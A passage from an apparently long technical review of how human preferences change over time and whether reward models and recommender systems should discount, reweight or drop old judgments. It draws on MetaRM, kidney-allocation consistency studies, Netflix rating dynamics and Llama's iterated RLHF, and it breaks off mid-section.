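The team also trained the same starting model twice by reinforcement learning, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% greater engagement depth. The experiment varied the prompts but not the preference labels, so it supports keeping up with what users are talking about but doesn't show that old judgments should be discarded.

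### The same problem with fixed correct answers

Testing judges on mathematics removes concept drift, because the right answer to a problem doesn't change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to pick the correct solution from a pair of solutions to a competition problem. Some judges learned from the solutions of older, weaker models and others from those of newer, stronger ones. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct solution with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

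Judges scored higher on new solutions when they were trained on new solutions rather than old ones. The gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points across nine combinations of model and training method, with the largest gain taking a judge from 53.3% to 60.9%. Judges trained on old solutions also scored lower on new solutions than on old ones, but so did judges with no special training, by three to five points. Newer models' mistakes are apparently harder to spot, so staleness may not explain all of a fall in a reward model's accuracy.

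Singh and colleagues also tested how judges trained only on new solutions perform on old ones, a comparison missing from Meta's results. These judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on the old solutions. Dropping the old data therefore did little harm to performance on old solutions, at least where both sets of labels follow the same rule.

Their results may help explain why Meta's drop was so much larger. Judges did up to ten points worse on problems they hadn't trained on, even when the solutions came from the same models. Meta's later batches probably included new conversations as well as new models, and some of the September model's advantage on its own batch may have come from familiar conversations.

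A reward model doesn't always fail on newer outputs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tuned a reward on answers from four models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth, checking 25,600 of the fifth model's answers per run against an answer key. The reward's probabilities were off by 7 percentage points on average, about half the error of a more conventional reward built on the same model, and the gap between reward and correctness didn't grow during training. But this task again had checkable answers, and correctness is a firmer target for a reward model to learn than which reply is more engaging.

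### MetaRM: old judgments, new answers

The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons after every round of training, as Meta did here and with Llama 2, but this is slow and expensive. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) proposes a method called MetaRM that needs only the old comparisons and some unlabeled answers from the current model.

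They began with a symptom. As reinforcement learning went on, the reward model gave more and more similar scores to different answers to the same prompt. MetaRM tries to restore the differences. Each training step works as follows, where θ stands for the reward model's parameters:

1. Take several answers to each prompt from the current chat model (five in the experiments) and measure how far apart their scores are. The measure, J, adds up sigmoid(|r(a) − r(b)|) over all pairs of answers and scales the total.
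2. Make a trial change to the parameters that increases J: θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ).
3. At θ′, calculate the gradient of the usual loss L on a batch of old comparisons.
4. Go back to θ and apply that gradient: θ_new = θ − α∇L(θ′).

The trial change never becomes permanent, and only the old human judgments determine the final step. Expanding L around θ gives approximately

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) + η∇L(θ) · ∇J(θ).

The last term is lowest when a training step that improves the fit to the old judgments also spreads out the scores of the new answers. MetaRM therefore favors patterns in the old comparisons that still help distinguish the new answers from one another. Unlike discounting, it does not factor in a comparison's age.

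Dou and colleagues tested it on a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. After every round of reinforcement learning, they adapted the reward model to the latest answers and trained again. GPT-4 then compared the resulting model with the model before any reinforcement learning, on 100 prompts per task. The table gives wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
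|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44–12 | 39–9 | 51–38 |
| 2 | 65–4 | 62–5 | 55–30 |
| 3 | 69–3 | 73–4 | 67–19 |
| 4 | 64–5 | 67–6 | 78–17 |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 72–20 |

Human judges' ratings showed a similar pattern. The best round also beat ordinary RLHF, by 54–15 on harmlessness, 65–5 on helpfulness and 62–31 on summaries. Choosing the best round favors MetaRM. Dou and colleagues also didn't compare MetaRM with a reward model retrained on fresh labels, the alternative a developer would most want to know about.

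The improvement stopped after three or four rounds, and results then declined. With only 100 prompts, each decline is small enough to be chance, but there was a decline in all three tasks and with both kinds of judge. Old comparisons may stop being informative as the answers resemble them less and less.

The measure J has a more basic weakness, which is that it rises when two scores move apart, whether or not the better answer gets the higher score. Dou and colleagues checked the reward model's accuracy only on the original kind of comparison, where MetaRM neither helped nor hurt. For the new answers, they show that the scores are more spread out and that the final chat model is better, but not that the reward model ranks those answers correctly. Similar scores may sometimes be right, because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised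 the repetitiveness of harmlessness answers from 0.07 to 0.47 on their index.

### Other ways to do without new labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the problem explicitly as covariate shift and reweight the old comparisons. Each one gets the weight

w = [π_new(A) π_new(B)] / [π_old(A) π_old(B)],

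where π_new(A) is the probability that the current model would write answer A, and π_old(A) is the probability for the model that wrote it. An old comparison counts for more if the current model is likelier to produce both answers. In principle this corrects fully for the change in answers, given enough data and unchanged preferences.

In a summarization test, with a larger reward model in place of human judges, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. However, the raw weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of about 1.01. They also changed the penalty that keeps the chat model close to an earlier version of itself, so that it keeps the model close to a more recent version instead. In a separate run, that change alone produced about two-thirds of the gain. The result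 is therefore better evidence for moving in short steps from a recent model than for reweighting old judgments.

Two later methods train the reward model on its own scores for new answers. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed it the chat model's internal states and train it to rank the answer it already scored highest above the one it scored lowest. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, sort answers by whether they score above or below the reward model's expected score for that prompt, and leave out those close to it. Their reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%.

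These methods can sharpen a standard the reward model has already learned, but new answers without new human judgments don't show whether people still hold it. If users had begun to prefer shorter replies, a reward model trained on its own rankings would keep favoring long ones, probably by a wider margin.

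## Kidney allocation choices: how far one person's judgments change in two weeks

Arena's votes and Meta's batches do not show how consistently one person judges the same pair of options, so a change of mind is hard to tell from ordinary inconsistency. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked the same people to make identical choices several times over a period of up to two weeks. The choices were about kidney transplants rather than AI answers, but they were comparisons between options, like most preference data.

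Participants read descriptions of two hypothetical patients and chose which should get priority for the only available kidney. Each description covered eight features, such as the years of life the transplant would add, the number of dependents and past violent crimes. A session had 60 choices and took about 22 minutes. Participants were asked to complete five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. The researchers analyzed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. Only 132 completed all five, over about eight days on average.

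Six scenarios came up twice in every session. Two were meant to be easy, with seven features favoring one patient and one favoring the other. In another two, two features favored each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features favored each patient. The researchers shuffled the features and the patients' positions to make repeats harder to recognize.

### Measuring stability

Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated scenario that match their most common answer. Someone who sees a scenario ten times and picks patient A eight times has a stability of 80%. On average, people departed from their most common answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and did so more often in harder scenarios.

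Two answers from the same person differ more often than that. If someone picks A with probability 0.8 each time, two of their answers differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. The measure also makes random answers look steadier than they are. Someone who answers ten times by flipping a coin will match their most common answer 62% of the time on average, because whichever answer comes up more often counts as their usual one.

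Model stability concerns the rule behind a person's answers. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which predicts choices from weighted features, to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients and corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

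If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is 0.35/0.5, or 0.70.

Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12 (0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). If people were merely inconsistent, the length of the gap shouldn't affect stability, so this is some evidence that their rules changed. But the relation is weak, and the longest gaps come mostly from people who completed all five sessions, who may differ from the rest.

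A person's models can also disagree because 60 answers are too few to estimate their rule accurately. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) checked this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, an earlier and smaller pair of kidney studies, using an artificial chooser that always followed fixed rules. Its session models agreed on only about 88% of pairs, while real people's models agreed on about 80%. So more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models could be estimation error, which the correction for chance agreement doesn't remove.

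### Close calls

People were least consistent when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. In the larger of the two earlier studies, with 52 people, participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time in three scenarios where almost everyone agreed, and 86–88% of the time in three that divided people. Misclicks probably don't explain the inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, because in the divisive scenarios, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer on average.

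Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is more than random noise because it is linked to difficulty. But this link doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, since the Bradley-Terry formula predicts it even when every score is fixed. Someone who scores A 2.75 points above B will pick A 94% of the time, and a lead of 1.39 points lowers that to 80%. The whole range of 6–20% could therefore come from people whose weights never changed. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time while following the same rule.

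### Four patterns of change

Keswani and colleagues looked for different kinds of change by splitting the participants at the median of each measure. "Steady" and "changing" in the table are therefore relative to the other participants.

| Answers | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
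| Steady | Changing | 49 | Started with a more complex rule, then simplified it in the same way |
| Changing | Steady | 55 | Kept using many features with little change |
| Changing | Changing | 153 | Kept using many features, but their weights shifted |

The people with steady answers may have simplified their rules because they were tired and no longer read everything, or because they had worked out what mattered to them by making the choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the right explanation can't be determined from the choices alone. A developer would probably want to ignore the effects of fatigue but learn from a considered change.

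The evidence that the group of 153 changed their weights lastingly is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and "model shift", but they calculate model shift as a running total of squared changes, which would rise even if the weights jumped back and forth at random. A better test would be the distance between each person's first and last models, with an allowance for estimation error. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that this group may simply have answered more randomly. Its members also spent less time on each scenario than the people whose answers changed but whose models stayed steady.

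### Predicting later choices

Unstable answers were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together had a gap of 5 points, but it did worse than the individual networks in every group.

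The researchers also trained each person's network on a single session and tested it on later ones. For the least stable group, the error rate rose with the number of queries since training. The rise was statistically significant in three of four tests and narrowly missed significance in the fourth (p = 0.06). The table shows the error rates their regression predicts for someone who completed all five sessions, assuming the regression uses the natural logarithm.

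| Session used for training | Most stable group, 10th later choice | Most stable group, last choice | Least stable group, 10th later choice | Least stable group, last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 13% | 16% | 27% | 28% |
| 3 | 14% | 15% | 26% | 29% |
| 4 | 14% | 14% | 25% | 29% |

The gap between the groups is 11 to 14 points by the tenth later choice, typically about two days after training. The later rise is one to four points for the least stable group and up to three for the most stable. Staleness could explain the rise, but most of the gap probably comes from how predictable people were from the start. The rise is also less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the regression treats many results from the same person as independent.

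### The noise floor

If someone given the same choice repeatedly picks A 80% of the time, even a perfect model of their preferences could predict only 80% of their answers. No amount of training can remove the other 20% of errors, which are called the noise floor. When a reward model gets later labels wrong, the cause may therefore be the person's inconsistency rather than a change in their standards.

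*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this with AI answers. Ten people judged 75 pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few judgments, the 95% interval for the overall figure is about 57% to 79%.

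That 68% agreement puts the limit on a model's accuracy between 68% and 80%, depending on how uncertainty is spread across the pairs. If a person gives their usual answer with probability p, their two answers to a pair agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so a perfect model could reach 80% if every pair were equally uncertain. The limit would be 68% if people answered some pairs at random and always answered the rest the same way. The same calculation for the clear preferences gives a limit between 74% and 85%. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicts 72.8% of clear preferences, which may be close to the best possible.

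A constant level of inconsistency in people's judgments can't explain why Meta's September reward model did so much worse on October's pairs than on September's, because it would lower both scores. Inconsistency could explain the drop only if October's pairs were much closer calls. The October model's higher score on them suggests that they weren't, unless it had trained on some of them. Comparing an old reward model with a newly trained one on the same new labels is a better test of staleness than comparing the old model with its earlier score, because the same inconsistency affects both models.

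Old answers are useful when a person is inconsistent but misleading when their preferences have changed. Suppose someone's preference is fixed and their answers match it 80% of the time. A developer who keeps only the latest of five answers will record the wrong preference 20% of the time, whereas the majority of all five is wrong only 6% of the time. But if the person changed their mind after the fourth answer, the majority will still reflect the old preference. A developer who mistakes inconsistency for change will discard useful older answers and end up with a less accurate model.

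### Repeats within and between sessions

Keswani and colleagues' design could have separated inconsistency from change over time by comparing repeats within a session to repeats across sessions. Answers given minutes apart mostly measure inconsistency, while answers from different sessions also include any change between them. But the researchers pool all the repeats. Boerstler and colleagues also showed scenarios twice per session in their larger study, but they don't report this comparison either.

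The calculation is simple. Let p be the probability that a person picks A in one session and q the probability in another. If their answers are independent within each session, then

disagreement between sessions − average disagreement within sessions = (p − q)².

If a person's probability of choosing one patient over another falls from 0.8 in the first session to 0.6 in the second, they will give conflicting answers to the same question an average of 40% of the time within sessions and 44% of the time between them. Even a 20-point shift adds only four percentage points of disagreement, so the test needs many repeated questions. The study has nearly 10,000 pairs of same-session answers before exclusions, which is probably enough to detect an average difference of that size. Keswani and colleagues have published the data, so other researchers could run the test.

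People may remember an answer they gave earlier in the same session, which would make them look too consistent within sessions and exaggerate the change between them. A passing mood would also count as change. Comparing sessions two days apart with sessions eight days apart would help distinguish moods from lasting change, because only lasting change should make disagreement grow with the gap.

Finding little drift in such a short study is also weak evidence about drift over a year. At the rate Chen and colleagues measured on Arena, 1.71 points a month, rejections would rise by less than half a point in eight days. The participants were also laypeople deciding about imaginary patients. Transplant doctors might be more consistent, and someone choosing between two emails might be more or less consistent.

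Developers could measure both inconsistency and change by showing annotators some earlier pairs again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, but note that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in widely used preference datasets. They did find repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with AI models. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions, which a change of standards seems unlikely to explain.

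Removing inconsistent annotators would reduce the noise, but it could also change the standard a model learns. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Part of that gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to vary. But excluding the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If a developer filtered new data this way and left old data unfiltered, people would seem to have become stricter about harm even if nobody had changed their mind.

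## Netflix film ratings: modelling change instead of discarding old ratings

Netflix's customers rated films over six years, much longer than the roughly two weeks of the kidney study. The company released more than 100 million of these ratings, with their dates, for the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to beat the accuracy of its recommender system by 10%. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) used them to test whether a model should give old ratings less weight. Predictions got worse when it did, but improved when the model accounted for how people change.

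Customers rated films from one to five stars, so each rating judges a film on its own rather than against another, and on a finer scale than thumbs up or down. About 480,000 customers rated 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. The average customer rated 208 films on about 40 different days, according to the 2010 version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*. Each customer's test ratings came later than their training ratings, so a model had to predict later judgments from earlier ones.

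### Two shifts in the average rating

In early 2004 the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Koren considers three explanations. Most customers in the data joined in 2004 or later, and they may have been easier to please. Netflix may have become better at matching people with films they would like. Or people in general may have become more generous with stars, perhaps because Netflix changed the labels, so that five stars meant "loved it" instead of "superb movie".

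Newcomers can't be the whole explanation, because customers who had been rating films since before 2003 also gave higher ratings from early 2004. To test the other two explanations, Koren split each predicted rating into a general part (how generous the person is and how popular the film is) and a matching part (how well the film suits that person). The matching part rose steadily from early 2004, as it would if recommendations kept improving. The general part rose once, by less, and then stayed level. That fits a change in labels, but Koren had no record of one. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) lists similar possible explanations and concludes that the cause is unknown.

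Ratings also rose with a film's age. Older films might be better, or people might choose them more carefully but watch new releases even if they don't suit them. The matching part rose almost in a straight line with age. The general part rose only between about 1,000 and 1,500 days, which could be a side effect of the 2004 jump. When Koren looked only at films older than 1,500 days, the general part no longer rose, so careful choice is the better explanation. *The evolving perception of controversial movies* (2015) also reports higher ratings for older films on IMDb, and suggests that people return to old films only if they are good.

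So a good part of the rise in ratings was covariate shift. People were rating films that suited them better, and a developer would have been largely wrong to conclude from the higher averages that customers had become more lenient.

### The trial of discounting

Koren tried discounting older ratings exponentially, at several rates and on two families of models. Predictions improved as he weakened the discount and were best with none. He reports that extensive experiments showed this consistently but gives no error figures, so it is unknown how much accuracy discounting lost.

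He explains that old ratings are still useful because much of a person's taste persists, and because the ratings also help the model learn about films. If many people gave two thrillers the same rating in 2001, the films are probably alike, which still helps predict ratings in 2005. Discounting old ratings weakens this evidence along with the outdated opinions. The model needs the evidence because it has only about 200 ratings per person.

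One of Koren's own models does give old ratings less weight. It predicts a person's rating of a film from their ratings of related films, and older ratings influence the prediction less. The model learns how quickly this influence fades for each person. In training, however, an error on an old rating counts as much as an error on a new one, so the model learns which films are related from all the data. This approach lowered the error on the contest's measure from 0.9002 to 0.8885.

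### A rating in four parts

Koren's main model predicts the rating that user u gives film i on day t as

rating = μ + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + q_i · p_u(t).

1. μ is the average of all ratings.
2. b_i(t) is the film's bias, or how far above or below average people rate it. It has a fixed part and a part that changes every ten weeks or so, because films go in and out of favor.
3. b_u(t) is the user's bias, or how generous they are. It has a fixed part, a gradual trend and a separate adjustment for each day.
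4. q_i · p_u(t) is the match. The list q_i describes the film on qualities that the model infers from the ratings, such as comedy versus drama, and p_u(t) describes how much the user likes each quality. The user's tastes can change, but the film's qualities stay fixed.

The full version also uses the list of films a person has rated, whatever ratings they gave. Training fits all the model's parameters at once and penalizes large values, so the model includes little change over time unless the ratings support it.

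The model includes a daily adjustment because the ratings a person gives on one day tend to cluster around one value. Koren told Communications of the ACM (2009) that he might rate films very differently from one day to the next. The cause may be mood, comparison with other films rated that day, or another member of the household using the account. Nobody can know the adjustment for a future day, so the model sets it to zero. Adjusting for past days still helps, because it keeps one day of unusually generous ratings from distorting the estimate of a person's lasting taste.

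### A harsher user with the same taste

Suppose a user called Maya rates thrillers half a star above her own average and comedies half a star below it. Between 2003 and 2005 she becomes a full star harsher, but her taste doesn't change. If the overall average is 3.6 and the films are of average popularity, her expected ratings are as follows.

| Year | Maya's bias | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
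| 2003 | +0.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | −0.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Maya's typical ratings were 4.5 for thrillers and 3.5 for comedies in 2003, and 3.5 and 2.5 in 2005. A model with one fixed bias, trained on equal numbers of ratings from each year, would predict 4.0 for thrillers and 3.0 for comedies, which is half a star off in both years. If Maya had rated mostly thrillers in 2003 and mostly comedies in 2005, the model would do worse. It would estimate a gap of nearly two stars between the genres, when the true gap is one.

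Discarding a viewer's 2003 ratings would fix the bias but waste evidence about her taste. Suppose she rated 80 films in 2003 and 20 in 2005, half of them thrillers each year, and individual ratings vary around their expected value by about one star. Estimating the gap between her ratings of thrillers and other films from the 2005 ratings alone gives a typical error of √(1/10 + 1/10), or 0.45 stars. A model that estimates a separate bias for each year can use all 100 ratings, which reduces the error to √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.20 stars.

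This works because Maya rated both genres in both years. Her ratings fell by the same amount for each, which suggests that she was rating more harshly. If only her comedy ratings had fallen, the model would have attributed the change to taste. If she had stopped watching thrillers by 2005, it would have been impossible to tell from her own ratings whether her scale or her taste had changed.

### The gain in accuracy

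The contest measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9514 and the winning entry 0.8554. The first five rows below are for models without the matching part.

| Model | What changes over time | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Biases only | Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Biases only | Film biases | 0.9771 |
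| Biases only | Film biases and gradual trends in user biases | 0.9731 |
| Biases only | The same, plus daily adjustments to user biases | 0.9605 |
| Biases only | The same, plus how strongly each user responds to a film's popularity | 0.9555 |
| Biases and matching, 200 qualities | Nothing | 0.8911 |
| Biases and matching, 200 qualities | Film biases, user biases and tastes | 0.8799 |

The model that ignores personal taste but includes all the time effects was nearly as accurate as Netflix's own system. In the full model, the time effects lowered the error by 0.011 stars with 200 qualities and by 0.016 stars with ten. These reductions are small, but the contest's goal was to improve on Netflix's system by less than a tenth of a star.

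The daily adjustments produced the largest single gain, so much of what looked like changing preferences lasted no more than a day. Part of that gain might not be available in practice, because the model could estimate a person's mood for some test ratings from other ratings they gave the same day. For many test ratings, it had no other rating from that person that day.

### How long a taste lasts

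In *Streaming Recommender Systems*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) estimate how fast tastes change, reporting a "half-time" of 3.12 years for users' tastes and 13.06 years for films' traits. The estimates come from the first half of a small set of ratings from the website MovieLens, not from Netflix. The full set has 100,000 ratings by 706 users between 1996 and 2015.

Their model treats each person's tastes as a random walk, which adds a little uncertainty every day. The half-time is the point at which this squared correlation falls to 0.5:

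correlation² = V / (V + σ²δ).

V is the model's initial uncertainty about the person's tastes, σ² is the rate of drift and δ is the time that has passed. The half-time is therefore V/σ². If the model's initial estimate of someone's tastes is precise, V is small and the half-time is short, even if that person's tastes change no faster than anyone else's.

The half-time therefore reflects the amount of data as well as the speed of change. Chang and colleagues conclude from their figures that films' traits change more slowly than users' tastes, but the drift rate they report is about 60 times higher for films. Unless they switched the two rates by mistake, the longer half-time for films comes from greater uncertainty about films. Either way, 3.12 years is not the age at which a rating loses half its value, and it is even less informative about judgments of AI answers.

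The method had an error of 0.809 when predicting the following week's Netflix ratings, compared with 0.845 for a version of Koren's model and 0.861 for a model that ignored time. This supports modelling change, although the test differs from the one in the contest.

### When recent data alone do better

Matuszyk, Vinagre and colleagues found that forgetting improved predictions on eight datasets, including ratings from 1,000 Netflix users (*Forgetting Methods for Incremental Matrix Factorization in Recommender Systems*). Some of their methods use only a person's latest ratings to update the model's estimate of that person's tastes, but keep what the model learned about the films from an initial batch of everyone's ratings. These methods therefore avoid much of the loss that Koren describes. Matuszyk and colleagues take the improvement as proof that preferences drift, but one of their methods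 discards *new* ratings that clash with a person's earlier taste. That can help just by removing noise, such as the rating of a film bought as a present.

*Are We Forgetting Something?* (Verachtert, Michiels and Goethals, 2022) tested sliding windows on two news sites and three online shops. A standard method that recommends items similar to those a person has viewed worked best with two to five hours of data on the news sites and 10 to 99 days in the shops. Each dataset had only one test period, so the exact lengths are uncertain, but the difference between news and shopping is large.

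Much of the conflict between Koren's findings and those of Verachtert and colleagues comes from their different prediction tasks. Verachtert and colleagues predicted which item a person would look at next, and yesterday's article is a poor guess even if the reader's interests haven't changed. Koren predicted how many stars a person would give a film they had already chosen to rate, so the film's age couldn't make it a wrong guess.

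### What recommender systems do now

Current systems often keep some kinds of records longer than others. The e-commerce company Shopify drops clicks after 30 days and carts, favorites and checkouts after 90, but keeps purchases of any age (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026, *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify*). Introducing these limits, together with extra training on first-time purchases, improved recommendations of products new to the buyer by about 10%. The test doesn't show how much of that improvement came from dropping old records.

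Netflix has also found uses for older history. Joshi, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Sliding Window Training*, worked with a model that can read only 100 of a person's actions at a time. Their method keeps older data in use by moving the 100-action window back through the person's history during training. Compared with a model trained on only the latest 100 actions, one trained on windows from the whole history ranked the correct next item 1.2% worse, while one trained on a mix of recent windows and windows reaching up to 1,000 actions back ranked it 8.8% better. Some of the test data were old, which favors the mix.

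Google goes further in Discover, the personalized feed in its search app, by distinguishing two reasons an item becomes stale (Bai, Han and colleagues, *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems*, 2026). A newer item can supersede it, as when a baseball player's signing makes a report on his negotiations obsolete. Or it can lose its relevance with time, like a guide to tonight's meteor shower. An age cutoff handles both badly, because one long enough to keep useful articles also keeps stale news.

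Discover uses two filters, one for each cause of staleness. The first is a language model that reads an old item and a newer one on the same subject and judges whether the newer one makes the old one stale. The second predicts from an item's content what share of its first 30 days of visits it will have received by a given age, and removes the item once that share reaches a set limit, such as 90%. In an A/B test, human raters judged that 11.2% of the items the filters made less visible were stale, compared with 4.3% of those they made more visible. For a combination of age cutoffs and click-based rules, the figures were 4.1% and 4.0%, so those rules were hardly better than chance at picking out stale items. Users' complaints about stale items fell by 54.9% over two years, but there was no control group for that comparison.

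These filters remove articles, not records of what users liked, but preference data could be sorted in a similar way. You can't tell from a comparison's age whether it is still useful. A new software release can suddenly make an old comparison of two product recommendations obsolete, while one in which a rater penalized an invented fact stays useful.

### From films to AI answers

Koren's largest gains came from a kind of change that mostly cancels out of comparisons. If one person rates films A and B on the same day, the model predicts a difference of

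b_A(t) − b_B(t) + (q_A − q_B) · p_u(t).

The user's bias has disappeared, just as the acceptance threshold does in a reward model trained on comparisons. Only changes in the popularity of films and in people's tastes remain. Modelling the changes in popularity lowered the error by only 0.003, and Koren doesn't report the separate effect of modelling changes in taste. His results are therefore better evidence for modelling change in absolute labels, such as thumbs-down votes or Arena's increasingly common "both are bad", than in comparisons.

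The average film in the Netflix data had about 5,600 ratings, so the model could use different people's ratings of the same film from different years. Preference data usually lack this overlap. Most AI answers are judged once or a few times, and a reward model has to infer their qualities from the text. The saved reference answers that Chen and colleagues recommend would supply some of the missing overlap.

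Few preference datasets follow individuals for long. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on adapting to individual users, notes that Anthropic's HH dataset doesn't identify its raters and records only their chosen and rejected answers. It also says that Chatbot Arena has no lasting user IDs, whereas *EpiPersona* (2026) uses Arena data with several records per user. The two papers may differ on whether a network address counts as a user. PRISM identifies its participants, but *Drift* (2025), a paper on personalizing language models, reports an average of only 19.5 examples per participant, less than a tenth of the Netflix figure. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) comes closer, with 3,603 annotators and a median of 67 comparisons each.

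If the data doesn't show who made each judgment, a developer can still model changes that most users share, as long as the judgments are dated. For example, the weight on brevity could vary by month while the weight on accuracy stays fixed. But the developer couldn't tell whether existing users had changed their minds or newcomers had different tastes, and couldn't correct for one person judging differently on a bad day.

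Koren's finding that it is best not to discount old ratings may not apply to reward models. He needed every old rating because he was estimating each person's tastes separately. A reward model that pools millions of votes has far more evidence about average tastes than Koren had about any one person's, so it may lose much less by discounting old votes.

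## Llama 2 and iterated training: keeping or dropping earlier rounds of feedback

Dropping old data can make a model worse even if people's standards haven't changed. In 2023, Meta trained Llama 2's chat model in five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The third version learned only from answers by the second, and it got worse at writing rhyming poems.

### What Meta dropped and what it kept

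Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, explain how a round worked. Annotators wrote prompts and chose between two answers from different variants of the model. Meta collected these comparisons in weekly batches, more than 1.4 million in all, and trained its reward models on them. It then improved the chat model by rejection sampling:

1. Take several answers to each prompt from the latest chat model.
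2. Score them with the best reward model available.
3. Train the chat model to imitate the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

Up to V3, the answers in the first step came only from the previous version. The chat model kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at making lines rhyme. For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all earlier rounds. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but they give no figures.

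The evidence is a single observation from reading the model's output. Each version also had more prompts and a better reward model than the last, so bringing back the old answers may not fully explain the recovery. Still, dropping them could plausibly have hurt V3's rhyming. If V2 seldom rhymed well, even its best poems would have been poor examples, and V3 had no others to imitate.

Meta had dropped only answers written by earlier chat models. It kept the human comparisons, and trained its helpfulness reward model on every helpfulness comparison it had collected, plus an equal amount of safety comparisons and public data. Some of the public data compared answers from other organizations' models, but Touvron and colleagues saw no harm from including it. The reward model's accuracy was still rising with the amount of data when they stopped. So the rhyming problem is evidence about a chat model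 losing an ability, but it is little evidence about whether to discard old judgments.

The difference between reusing old comparisons and reusing old answers matters more when standards change, because the verdict in an old comparison may be out of date. If a developer keeps only the answers, it can score them again with the latest reward model and reuse those that do well by current standards.

### Llama 3: all comparisons for one model, recent ones for the other

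*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had so far, but tuned the chat model mainly on the latest batches. Meta did this tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on comparisons without using a reward model.

Meta's reason was that recent comparisons involve answers more like those the current model writes. This addresses covariate shift and doesn't assume that annotators had changed their minds. It also makes sense that the two models need different data. A reward model has to rank both good and bad answers, so it can still learn from a comparison of two clumsy answers from the first round. DPO makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, which has little visible effect if the current model would rarely write either.

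Meta doesn't report how other splits performed, so Llama 3 shows what one large developer chose but not whether that choice works best. Meta followed the same policy for the reward models behind its character chatbots, and Nie and colleagues found that reward models trained on all the data to date stayed accurate on older batches.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to a test. It compares a reward model trained only on pairs from the first iteration, labeled by an existing reward model, with one trained only on newer pairs meant to follow the chat model as it changed. Compared with using both kinds, using only the older pairs lowered the chat model's scores by 6.3 points on the AlpacaEval benchmark and 3.5 on Arena-Hard, although the reward model's own performance barely changed. Using only the newer pairs made the reward model slightly worse but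 lowered the chat model's scores less. A developer who had to choose would probably keep the newer pairs.

### A simulated judge that never changes its mind

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested keeping and dropping earlier rounds of feedback under controlled conditions. They replaced human annotators with a seven-billion-parameter reward model that stayed the same throughout, so concept drift could not have caused any loss from dropping old comparisons.

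They ran four rounds. In each round, a chat model with 410 million parameters wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated judge picked the better one. They then trained a new reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments, and used it to train the chat model by reinforcement learning. The table shows the training data for the fourth reward model under each of three policies.

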